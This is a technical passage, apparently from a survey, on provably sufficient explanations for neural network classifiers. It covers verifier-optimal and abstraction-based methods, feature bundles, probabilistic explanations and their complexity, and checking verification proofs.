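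### Sorting features into three groups

De Palma and colleagues argue that subset-minimality is an unrealistic standard when verifiers routinely time out. They propose instead the verifier-optimal explanation, which is defined relative to a particular verifier. For each feature, the verifier either proves it irrelevant, finds a counterexample showing that it matters, or leaves it undecided. The explanation consists of the features in the last two groups.

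The standard method holds an undecided feature at its actual value in all later queries, whereas FaVeX lets it vary. In the FaVeX paper's example with nine features from a breast-cancer dataset, the verifier proves features 1 to 5 irrelevant, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and times out on feature 7. Under the standard method, it then proves feature 8 irrelevant and times out on feature 9, so the explanation is {6, 7, 9}, with 7 and 9 undecided. Under FaVeX, it finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9, so the explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only 7 undecided.

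The next table compares the two definitions on convolutional networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The figures are again averages over only a few images, ten for 3-layer networks and three for 7-layer networks.

| Network and dataset | Definition | Pixels kept | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer, MNIST | standard | 247.8 | 0 | 247.8 | 2,690 |
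| 3-layer, MNIST | verifier-optimal | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 |
| 3-layer, CIFAR-10 | standard | 461.0 | 0 | 461.0 | 8,984 |
| 3-layer, CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 |
| 7-layer, MNIST | standard | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 14,318 |
| 7-layer, MNIST | verifier-optimal | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10 | standard | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 25,487 |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 |

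The 7-layer network has about 230,000 ReLUs for CIFAR-10 images and somewhat fewer for the smaller MNIST images. On MNIST, the standard definition took almost four hours per image and produced no counterexamples, while the new definition took 74 minutes and produced 207.

The standard method fails here because its set of free pixels nearly stops growing once the verifier can no longer prove anything. Each later query adds one pixel to roughly the same set. That is too small a change to alter the network's prediction, but the verifier still can't prove it harmless. If the undecided pixels are also left free, the region grows with every query until it contains counterexamples that an attack can find. Finding one also ends the query early.

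### What "shown to matter" means

A counterexample found in this way may depend on changes to undecided features. Suppose the radius in the three-feature network is 0.7, the order is 1, 2, 3, and the query for feature 2 times out. The standard method fixes feature 2, frees feature 3 (the lowest score is then 0.5) and returns {2}. FaVeX's method lets feature 2 vary, finds the counterexample (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) with m = −0.2, and labels feature 3 as shown to matter. It returns {2, 3}, although either feature alone is sufficient. The counterexample flips the answer by changing all three features, so it does not prove that feature 3 must stay fixed when feature 2 does.

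The label is therefore conditional on the undecided features. If they could all be freed together, the features with counterexamples would by themselves form a subset-minimal explanation. That is the case here, since {3} is subset-minimal at this radius. But if the undecided features can flip the answer without the labelled one, the labelled feature may be irrelevant. The 207 labelled MNIST pixels are also not a proven explanation, because the proof of sufficiency covers only the full set of about 457.

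Some labels can be strengthened with little computation by resetting the undecided features in a counterexample to their actual values and running the network again. If the answer still differs from the original, then changing only the labelled feature and features proved irrelevant is enough to change the answer. The labelled feature must then stay in the explanation as long as the irrelevant ones remain free.

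The breast-cancer example also violates the definition, which requires that the verifier cannot free any one kept feature while the rest stay fixed. The standard run shows that the verifier can free feature 8 in this way. A second pass that retests the labelled features with the undecided ones fixed would remove feature 8 from the explanation. The effect on size seems small, since the verifier-optimal explanations in the table are less than 3 per cent larger than the standard ones.

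FaVeX can also leave undecided features fixed when it could free them. If a later query succeeds while these features vary, its proof covers all of them too, but the published algorithm frees only the features under test.

Anyone who publishes an explanation with undecided features should list those features separately and say whether their values changed in the counterexamples for other features. They should also state the search method, traversal order and time limit, because the labels depend on them. On the 7-layer MNIST network, adding the restricted attack raised the number of labelled pixels from 151 to 196. On the 3-layer CIFAR-10 network, the number of pixels kept was almost the same under three traversal orders, but the number of those labelled ranged from 210 to 262. A time limit in seconds also makes the result depend on the computer. Limiting the number of ReLU splits instead,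 an alternative that De Palma and colleagues mention, would make the result easier to reproduce.

When the verifier cannot decide a query about a protected characteristic, the result gives an auditor no evidence about whether the network relies on that characteristic, so that query should get a longer time limit than the others.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Making the queries easier also yields more answers within the limit. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues first explain a smaller, abstract network whose output ranges always contain the original network's outputs. They build it by merging neurons that behave alike over the inputs in question, such as sigmoid neurons that all output nearly 1. Merging removes these neurons and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer's biases.

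A set is sufficient for the abstract network if the lowest possible logit of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible logit of every other class. Since the ranges contain the real outputs, the set is then sufficient for the original network too. If the test fails, the algorithm takes the counterexample and runs the original network on it:

1. If the original network also changes its answer, the counterexample is genuine and the feature stays in the explanation.
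2. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. The algorithm restores some of the merged neurons, which narrows the ranges, and repeats the test.

The first abstract network has 10 per cent of the original neurons, and each refinement adds another 10 percentage points. Since later queries are harder, the algorithm starts each new feature with the network size that worked for the previous one.

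In the three-feature network at a radius of 0.63, one could drop the node h2 and instead subtract any value between 0 and 0.1575 from the score. This smaller network is enough to free features 1 and 2. With all three features free, its lowest score is −0.0775, at (0.37, 0.37, 0.37). The original network gives 0.08 there, so the counterexample is spurious. With h2 restored, a complete verifier can prove that the empty set is sufficient for the original network.

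Bassan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary deletion in the same feature order. The table shows the average time to finish an explanation, and the average explanation size when they stopped both methods at a time limit.

| Dataset | Ordinary: time (s) | With abstraction: time (s) | Limit (s) | Ordinary: pixels at limit | With abstraction: pixels at limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 100 | 409 | 204 |
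| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502 | 231 |

The differences in size come from stopping early. If both methods run to the end with exact answers, they return the same explanation. For a user who has to stop at 100 seconds, one method gives an MNIST explanation half the size of the other's.

Refinement helps because no single network size is best throughout. On GTSRB, a query took 1.9 seconds on average with 10 per cent of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90 per cent. Small networks therefore free the easy pixels quickly, but their ranges are too wide for the difficult ones. At the MNIST limit, explanations had 204 pixels with refinement, compared with 507 from a fixed 10 per cent network, 286 from a fixed 50 per cent network and 373 from a fixed 90 per cent network. On CIFAR-10, refinement made almost no difference compared with a fixed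 70 per cent network (308 against 312 pixels).

Abstraction helped less on an MNIST network with ReLUs instead of sigmoids. With a limit of 20 seconds, it reduced the explanation only from 440 to 380 pixels. Saturated sigmoids are easy to merge because their outputs hardly vary, which may explain the larger gain on the sigmoid network.

The proof that the final explanation is subset-minimal assumes an exact check on the full network. CORA, the verifier used in these experiments, may overestimate the range of outputs, so a failed check on the full network can still be an "unknown". The explanation may then contain unnecessary features.

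### Freeing many features with one set of bounds

FAME, the method by Boumazouza and colleagues, uses incomplete verification for most of the work and then measures how much this could have cost. It starts with linear bounds. For each rival class i, bound propagation gives a linear function that is never below the rival's logit minus the predicted class's logit anywhere in the allowed region. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the actual input, and cᵢⱼ the most that changing feature j can add to it. Freeing a set A of features is safe if:

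for every rival i: bᵢ + (sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A) ≤ 0.

Each rival class thus has a budget of −bᵢ, and each freed feature uses up part of it. This is the same budget argument as for additive models, with a linear bound in place of the network. With two classes, it is optimal to free the features that use the least budget first. With more classes, a feature may use little of one rival's budget and much of another's, and finding the largest safe set is NP-hard. FAME greedily frees the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. In a single round, this was 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact MILP solver, and the explanations were on average fewer than nine pixels larger.

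In the three-feature network, the input to the second ReLU lies between −ε and ε when all features are free. Over that range, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.5·z + 0.5·ε, so:

m ≥ 0.875·x1 + 1.125·x2 + 2·x3 − 1.4 − 0.125·ε

At ε = 0.63, the budget is the right-hand side at (1, 1, 1), which is 2.52125. Freeing the three features uses 0.55125, 0.70875 and 1.26 of it, for a total of 2.52. FAME can therefore free all three at once, which interval arithmetic could not do. At ε = 0.64, the budget is 2.52 but freeing all three would use 2.56, so FAME frees features 1 and 2 and keeps feature 3, although the true lowest score is 0.04 and the empty set is still sufficient.

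Linear bounds get looser as more features vary. FAME therefore computes them for regions in which at most m features change at once, tries every m and frees the largest batch it finds. It then recalculates the bounds with those features free and repeats the process. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time, still using linear bounds. For the result to be correct, no batch may exceed m features, and the sum that later rounds check against the budget must include the features freed earlier. The published pseudocode allows m + 1 features and restarts this sum at zero, so anyone implementing it should check the finished set with one more query.

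To measure how far its explanation is from subset-minimal, FAME attacks each kept feature, searching for a counterexample that changes only that feature and the freed ones. If the attack succeeds, the feature has to stay. This conclusion is unconditional, unlike FaVeX's label, because no other undecided feature changes. The number of features for which the attack fails is an upper bound on how many are superfluous. VeriX+ with Marabou can then test these features exactly.

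| Network | FAME alone: pixels / time (s) | Possibly superfluous | After exact tests: pixels / time (s) | VeriX+ alone: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 225.1 / 8.8 | 44.2 | 224.4 / 13.7 | 13.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 122.1 / 5.6 | 104.1 | 113.5 / 33.8 | 56.7 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 332.7 / 5.3 | 11.9 | 332.7 / 9.3 | 56.2 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 322.4 / 7.4 | 219.6 | 322.4 / 138.1 | 185.0 |

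The worst-case figures are far too pessimistic. On the convolutional MNIST network, up to 104 pixels could have been superfluous, but the exact tests removed only about nine. On the convolutional GTSRB network, they removed none of a possible 220. Most of the gap therefore came from the fast, single-step gradient attack, and a stronger attack would probably narrow it.

A small gap doesn't mean the explanation is close to the smallest one. On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's result was almost exactly subset-minimal, yet VeriX+ alone produced smaller explanations in the earlier comparison. The four networks have only 20 ReLUs each, and linear bounds usually get looser with depth, so the true gap may be much larger on deep networks.

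Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with residual blocks, whose connections skip over layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. At a radius of 2/255, one round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed an average of 476 in about 32 minutes. The reported average for the complete method is lower, at 241, although its extra steps can only free more pixels. The last two averages are hard to reconcile, so the typical explanation, which consists of the pixels not freed, may have had roughly 550 pixels or nearly 800.

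### How large a network can be

Sufficiency can now be certified for much larger networks than minimality can. De Palma and colleagues put the practical range for subset-minimal explanations of high-dimensional inputs at 20 to 60 ReLUs. The aircraft networks described earlier had 300 ReLUs, but only five inputs. The table lists larger networks from the experiments in this section.

| Network | ReLUs | What the method established | Time per explanation |
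|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 (FAME) | over 4,000 | sufficient | about 32 minutes |
| Convolutional, MNIST (VeriX, incomplete checks) | 50,960 | sufficient | 31 minutes |
| Convolutional, GTSRB (VeriX, incomplete checks) | 106,416 | sufficient | 146 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 (FaVeX) | about 230,000 | sufficient, with counterexamples for 467 of 733 kept pixels | 109 minutes |

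No method proved a subset-minimal explanation for the 7-layer network, the largest of these, with about 17 million parameters. Its CIFAR-10 explanations kept 72 per cent of the pixels, so the guarantee covers changes only to the other 28 per cent.

It was also relatively easy to verify for its size, because its developers had trained it to be provably robust to small changes, which tightens its bounds. The verifier would probably leave more queries undecided on an ordinary network with as many ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that even their largest networks are small compared with those in many real applications, and that verifiers must improve before the method can scale to other architectures.

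## Explaining with groups of features or with probabilistic guarantees

A provably sufficient explanation can still be hard to understand. For the largest network in the previous section, the average explanation kept 733 separate pixels, and it is hard to see what those pixels have in common. One remedy is to explain the decision with groups of features, such as regions of an image. Another is to weaken the guarantee, so that the network's answer must stay the same for most completions instead of all.

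### Keeping or freeing whole groups

Bassan and Katz divide the features into non-overlapping bundles that together include every feature. The deletion procedure then frees one bundle at a time, letting each of its features vary over its own full range, and keeps the whole bundle if the verifier finds a counterexample. The features in the kept bundles form an ordinary sufficient explanation, because the query is the same as before. Earlier sections used small bundles, such as the three colour channels of a pixel, the inputs that encode housing status and the numbers in a word's embedding.

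Minimality now holds only among bundles. Removing any kept bundle breaks the guarantee, but a kept bundle may contain features that the explanation could do without. The three-feature network at (1, 1, 1) shows how much depends on the partition:

| Bundles | Minimal bundle explanations |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3} | {1, 2} or {3} |
| {1, 3} and {2} | {1, 3} |
| {2, 3} and {1} | {2, 3} |

Feature 3 is sufficient alone, but the last two partitions always pair it with another feature. Running the ordinary deletion procedure on the features inside the kept bundles would remove the extra one, but it would take more queries and break up the bundles. For the same reason, an auditor should give a protected characteristic its own bundle. If feature 1 were protected and shared a bundle with feature 3, the explanation would include feature 1 whether or not the decision depended on it.

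Bassan and Katz mention, as future work, restricting the features in a free bundle to coordinated changes. For an image region, this could mean that all its pixels brighten or darken by the same amount. Each free region would add one variable to the query instead of hundreds, but the guarantee would cover far fewer changes. Suppose the constant −0.4 in the three-feature network's score becomes +0.1. With every feature free, the lowest score is −0.15, at (1, 0, 0), so the empty set is not sufficient. If features 1 and 2 must move together, h2 is always 0 and the score never falls below 0.1, so the empty set is sufficient for these restricted changes.

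### Image regions on two datasets

Bassan and Katz tested bundles on the same MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images they had used for single pixels. They formed the regions with quickshift, a standard image-segmentation algorithm, and ranked them with the heuristic explainer LIME. Each ratio below is the explanation's size in pixels divided by a lower bound on the size of the smallest possible explanation.

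| Dataset and method | Finished within an hour | Average time (s) | Ratio to smallest bundle explanation | Ratio to smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bundles | 100% | 115.3 | 1.49 | 5.13 |
| MNIST, single pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 | – | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bundles | 100% | 119.6 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, single pixels | 100% | 140.8 | – | 1.23 |

On MNIST, bundles were about 28 times as fast as single pixels, and the true gap is larger because most single-pixel runs stopped at the time limit. On Fashion-MNIST, bundles saved only 15 per cent of the time. They also produced larger explanations. On MNIST, the size ratio roughly tripled, from 1.61 to 5.13. The paper reports this as a loss of 352 per cent, which is the difference between the two ratios rather than the relative increase.

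Even this overstates how much the explanations grew, because bundles also weaken the lower bound. If changing one region can flip the class, every explanation must contain at least one pixel from that region. The region therefore adds only 1 to the bound, although the smallest explanation may contain many more of the region's pixels.

There is little evidence that bundle explanations are easier to read. Bassan and Katz compared sample images side by side and judged the bundle explanations less complex and easier to understand, but they did not test this on other people. Regions look tidier than scattered pixels, but quickshift draws their outlines without using the network, so a neat outline around a sleeve does not show that the network recognises sleeves.

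### Concepts and latent features

Two recent methods take their units of explanation from inside the network. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". It splits an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. A set of concepts is sufficient if erasing any combination of the other concepts from the embedding leaves the class unchanged. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone is sufficient.

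This guarantee depends on several components outside the classifier. The concepts come from a fixed vocabulary of 150 to 300 terms. CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, supplies a direction for each term, and a learned linear map connects that space to the classifier's own. The "harbour" direction may also capture ships, since captions about harbours often mention them. The number of sufficient sets found also depends on the erasure method. For correctly classified cars, the same search found an average of 42.5 per image with one method, 31.6 with another and none with a third.

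300 concepts have too many combinations to test, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, running the head once with all other concepts erased is enough to check whether a set is sufficient. They support the assumption with experiments, but it can fail. Suppose a head uses three concepts and outputs "no" if exactly one is missing and "yes" otherwise. Erasing all three leaves the output at "yes", so the test would certify the empty set as sufficient, even though erasing any single concept changes the output. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only edited versions of one image's embedding, not other images.

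*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) proves a statement about every possible image, but only for prototype networks. These networks compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. They record the highest similarity to each prototype and compute the class scores as weighted sums of these similarities. The usual explanation shows the user the most similar prototypes, often ten.

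In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. An image has similarities 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, and the scores are:

emperor = 10·a1 + 10·a2 + 7·a3 = 47

royal = 5·a3 + 10·a4 + 15·a5 = 115

The usual explanation with one prototype would list the fourth, a royal penguin's beak, with similarity 8, which implies that no other similarity exceeds 8. But an image with similarities 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 fits this description and scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. Adding the second prototype, with similarity 3, limits the remaining three similarities to at most 3. In the worst case for royal, a1 and a3 are 3 and a5 is 0, which still gives royal the higher score, 95 against 81 for emperor, so the two prototypes are sufficient.

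The proof takes only arithmetic because the last layer is linear. A second version fixes the distances between individual image parts and prototypes, and uses the triangle inequality to bound the distances it leaves out. Neither version needs a solver. But the conditions concern similarities inside the network, which a person cannot check by looking at the image.

The explanations can also be very long. They contained an average of 8.8 prototypes on MNIST, 24.9 on a set of car photographs, 41.4 on CIFAR-10 and 239.3 on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. These experiments show that ten prototypes are often too few for this kind of proof. Soria and colleagues go further and conclude that nearly all the usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading. But an average above ten doesn't show that nearly all explanations need more than ten, and some of the length may come from the method's bounds,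 which allow combinations of similarities that no image produces.

### The same answer for most completions

Even with well-chosen groups, one unusual completion can force an explanation to grow. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, point out that altering a small patch of an image can often change its class. An exact explanation may then have to cover much of the picture, however small the object in it. They propose to require the same class only with probability δ. If z is a random input, S is sufficient at level δ when:

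P(κ(z) = c, given that zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ.

S is called a δ-relevant set, a δ-sufficient reason or, in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), a probabilistic abductive explanation. The heuristic explainer Anchors estimates a probability of this kind by sampling.

In the three-feature network with only x1 fixed at 1, the score is m = 1.25·x2 + 2·x3 − 0.65. The answer is "no" when 1.25·x2 + 2·x3 ≤ 0.65. In the unit square of possible values for x2 and x3, this region is a right triangle with legs 0.52 and 0.325, so its area is 0.0845. If the completions are uniformly distributed, 91.55 per cent of them keep the "yes".

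| Kept features | Share of completions with "yes" |
|---|---|
| none | 76.3% |
| {1} | 91.55% |
| {2} | 96% |
| {3} | 100% |
| {1, 2} | 100% |

At δ = 0.9, any single feature is enough. A small change in δ can change the result completely. Trying to delete the features in the order 3, 2, 1 leaves {1} at δ = 0.91 and {2} at δ = 0.92.

The share also depends on how one draws the completions. If each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the share for {1} falls to 75 per cent. Wäldchen and colleagues warn that drawing completions from realistic data can hide what the classifier uses. Suppose a faulty boat detector recognises water instead of boats. If all realistic completions of a boat include water, fixing the boat's pixels keeps the answer "boat", and the detector seems to work. Completions that ignore the link between boats and water would expose the fault.

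With continuous features, even a share of 100 per cent does not prove sufficiency. In the earlier example of a tie, where the constant 0.4 becomes 1, fixing x3 = 1 fails only at the point (0, 0, 1). That point has zero area, so the share is 100 per cent although {3} is not sufficient.

### Why these sets are hard to find

An ordinary verifier query cannot settle whether a set reaches the level δ, because it finds one counterexample and does not count the rest. Wäldchen and colleagues show that answering exactly is PP-hard, where PP is a class of problems about whether most cases have some property. Deciding whether any set of at most k features reaches the level is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, one must search for a set and also solve a counting problem for each candidate. They prove this for logical circuits with 0-or-1 inputs, which ReLU networks can simulate, so the problem is at least as hard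 for ReLU networks.

Sampling makes the counting manageable if the user does not need a definite answer for sets whose share is just below δ. Running the network on 2·ln(3)/γ² random completions is enough to tell a share of at least δ from one below δ − γ, with an error probability of one third. For γ = 0.01, that is about 22,000 runs. Replacing the 3 in the formula with one million reduces the error probability to one in a million and requires about 276,000 runs. These numbers do not grow with the number of features, but finding a small set remains hard. With d features, keeping all of them already gives a set within a factor of d of the smallest size. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1 − α) for any α above 0, even with this tolerance.

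The deletion procedure also no longer guarantees a minimal explanation, because fixing another feature can now lower the share. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, a classifier labels a photograph of a cat and a dog "cat", and fixing the dog's pixels makes that label less likely.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with the same pattern as the three-concept head above. The tree has three 0-or-1 features and outputs "no" when exactly two of them are 1. It outputs "yes" at (1, 1, 1) and at four of the other seven possible inputs, so the empty set qualifies as an explanation at δ = 0.625. Freeing only one feature lowers the share of "yes" outputs to 0.5, so the deletion procedure cannot remove any feature and returns all three.

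For decision trees, finding an exact subset-minimal explanation takes polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation for every decision tree, but they identify restricted kinds of tree for which such an algorithm exists. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) achieves polynomial time for all decision trees by relaxing the definition of a probabilistic explanation.

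When the distribution is a fixed dataset, each check is easy because a program can go through the rows. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a subset-minimal set for one decision of a neural network is still NP-hard in this case. A dataset can also be a very weak test. If no other applicant in it has the same income, fixing income leaves only the applicant's own row, and the share of remaining rows with the same decision is 100 per cent whatever the network does elsewhere.

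Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty disappears when the share is averaged over all inputs instead of computed for a single decision, because fixing another feature can never lower this average. In the tree above, fixing feature 1 lowers the share at (1, 1, 1) from 62.5 to 50 per cent, but raises the average from about 53 to 56 per cent. Deletion then finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time for any model on a fixed dataset. (The published loop stops at the first indispensable feature, but it should continue until all the remaining features are indispensable.) Such a set describes which features the model uses overall, so it does not explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

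### What a high share can hide

Even a high share allows a few completions to fail, and those are often the ones an auditor is looking for. Suppose a loan network refuses every applicant with one particular combination of ten 0-or-1 features. An explanation that leaves all ten free can still reach 99.9 per cent, because only one completion in 1,024 fails. Bassan and Katz object that probabilistic explanations jeopardise soundness.

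A more serious problem is that a probabilistic explanation can omit a feature that reverses the decision on its own. In the last example, changing any one of the tree's three features can reverse the decision, so an exact explanation must include all three, but the probabilistic explanation at δ = 0.625 is empty. If one of the features were the applicant's sex, the explanation would omit it. A single verifier query can detect this case by letting only the protected characteristic vary.

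A short probabilistic explanation can still help a reader if its publisher states the share of completions that keep the decision, the distribution of the completions and at least one counterexample. For the three-feature network, the publisher would give feature 1 as the explanation, a share of 91.55 per cent under uniform completions, and the counterexample (1, 0, 0), which gets a "no".

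## Checking the certificate

A recipient can check a subset-minimal explanation without trusting the tool that produced it. Confirming that every kept feature is needed takes one run of the network per feature. Confirming that the set is sufficient is harder because sufficiency depends on an UNSAT answer, so it requires a second verifier or a proof that a simple program can check.

### Running the counterexamples

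The first step is to run the network on the actual input v and confirm that v gets the stated class, lies in the allowed region and obeys every input constraint. Otherwise there may be no permitted completions at all, and any set would pass. The counterexample for a kept feature j must then pass four tests:

1. It equals v in every kept feature other than j.
2. Its other values lie within the allowed region.
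3. It obeys the input constraints.
4. The network gives it a different class.

For the explanation {1, 2} in the three-feature network, the counterexample (0, 1, 0) passes the test for feature 1, and (1, 0, 0) passes the test for feature 2. The tests depend only on the final set, so it doesn't matter when the tool found each counterexample. A feature kept because of a timeout has no counterexample to test.

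Two programs may round the same network's output differently, so they can disagree about a counterexample that is very close to a tie. Earlier verification competitions allowed small violations of the specification, and Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet its conditions exactly. If its output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool is not penalized, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's UNSAT answer. The same rule would suit explanations. The kept features should match v exactly, and a counterexample that depends on the fourth decimal place should count as undecided.

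### Asking a second verifier

The deletion procedure may have relied on hundreds of UNSAT answers, but only the last one needs checking. It covers every feature left free at the end, so if it is right, the earlier ones are too. A second verifier therefore has to repeat only one query, or nine if the tool tests each rival digit separately.

Verifiers make mistakes. On the 3,373 instances of the 2026 competition's main track, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the other five tools had 28 between them, including one from the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances. These figures include missing counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. They may also leave out some false proofs, because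 the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can then detect a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by planting the counterexamples. Its 26 networks misclassify 206 chosen inputs, and their training makes those inputs hard for ordinary attacks to find. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, which VeriX+ uses as its verifier.

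Checking a result with a second verifier is most useful when the two tools share little code. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both. The second tool must also prove its answer. SobolBox doesn't meet this requirement because it reports UNSAT when sampled outputs suggest that no violation exists. These answers are "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description.

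### A proof for one leaf

Alternatively, the first verifier can supply a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this ability to Marabou. A verifier based on the simplex method splits ReLUs into cases until the linear constraints in each remaining case, or leaf, contradict each other. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that some weighted sum of these constraints is plainly impossible, and the weights serve as the certificate.

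Take the query for {3} in the three-feature network, and the leaf where x1 ≥ x2. Both ReLUs then pass their inputs through unchanged, which gives three equations:

E1: h1 − x1 − x2 − 1 = 0

E2: h2 − x1 + x2 = 0

E3: m − h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.4 = 0

The bounds are x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and, because the query looks for a "no", m ≤ 0. The certificate is the vector (1, −0.25, 1). Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives:

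m − 0.75·x1 − 1.25·x2 − 0.6 = 0

Within the bounds, the left side is at most −0.6, so it can't equal 0 and the leaf contains no counterexample. In the other leaf, h2 is 0, and the vector (1, 0, 1) gives m + 0.25·h2 − x1 − x2 − 0.6 = 0. The left side is again at most −0.6, so this leaf contains no counterexample either. The two vectors, six numbers in total, therefore prove that {3} is sufficient.

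A false claim has no such proof. If a faulty verifier reported that {1} was sufficient, it would have to supply a vector for the leaf that contains (1, 0, 0). That input satisfies all the equations, so every weighted sum of them equals 0 there, and no vector can make the sum negative throughout the leaf.

The weights can be slightly wrong and still prove the result. With −0.24 in place of −0.25, the sum has a leftover term of 0.01·h2. Since h2 is at most 1, the left side is still at most −0.59. A fast solver can therefore find the weights in floating-point arithmetic, and a slower program can check the final sum exactly.

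Other tools write everything as inequalities, Ax ≤ b. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the conditions for a valid certificate λ in this form:

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

For the leaf above, the equations reduce the requirement m ≤ 0 to 0.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 ≤ −0.6. Adding 0.75 times the bound −x1 ≤ 0 and 1.25 times the bound −x2 ≤ 0 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.6.

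### The whole proof and its size

A full proof is a tree that follows the verifier's search. The checker confirms that the query at the root is the intended one, that each split covers both cases of a ReLU, and that the vector at each leaf gives a contradiction. It also checks lemmas, which are bounds that follow from the ReLU rule. For example, x1 − x2 is at most 1, so h2 is at most 1. With this lemma, the vector (1, 0, 1) gives a left side of at most 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35 in both cases, so the proof needs no split.

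Isac and colleagues tested their method on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 queries. Producing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. They switched off most of the Marabou features that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown relative to the full tool may be larger. Of more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of these unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds, so the UNSAT answers were right even though some certificates were wrong.

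Memory is the larger problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If a method always gave short proofs, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shrink proofs by tracing which lemmas each contradiction uses and deleting the rest. They also drop lemmas that a contradiction can spare. In the split-free proof above, any upper bound on h2 below 2.4 would do, so the lemma is unnecessary if the query already includes one. The table gives averages per UNSAT query:

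| Benchmark | Vectors, original | Vectors, reduced | Checking, original (s) | Checking, reduced (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 |
| MNIST digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The reduction increased average verification time on these benchmarks by 2 to 24 per cent. Without it, 57 of 180 aircraft queries ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. No query ran out of memory with the simplest version of the reduction, although 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

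An explanation of a digit needs nine such proofs, one per rival class. If they were of similar size, checking them all would take about four hours in the original form and 40 minutes in the reduced form. Wu and colleagues also note in their description of Marabou 2.0 that proof production supports only some of Marabou's features. The competition does not yet require UNSAT proofs, and its organisers call this a longer-term goal.

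### Verified proof checkers

A proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker can catch many errors in the search, but rounding could still change the sign of a sum very close to 0.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that the new checker uses Farkas' lemma correctly, that ReLU splits cover every case, and that each of Marabou's eight lemma rules is valid. They left for future work the final theorem, that a query is unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts its proof tree. On 90 robot-navigation queries, the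 new checker took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for Marabou's built-in checker. They attribute much of the gap to data structures chosen to make the program easy to verify.

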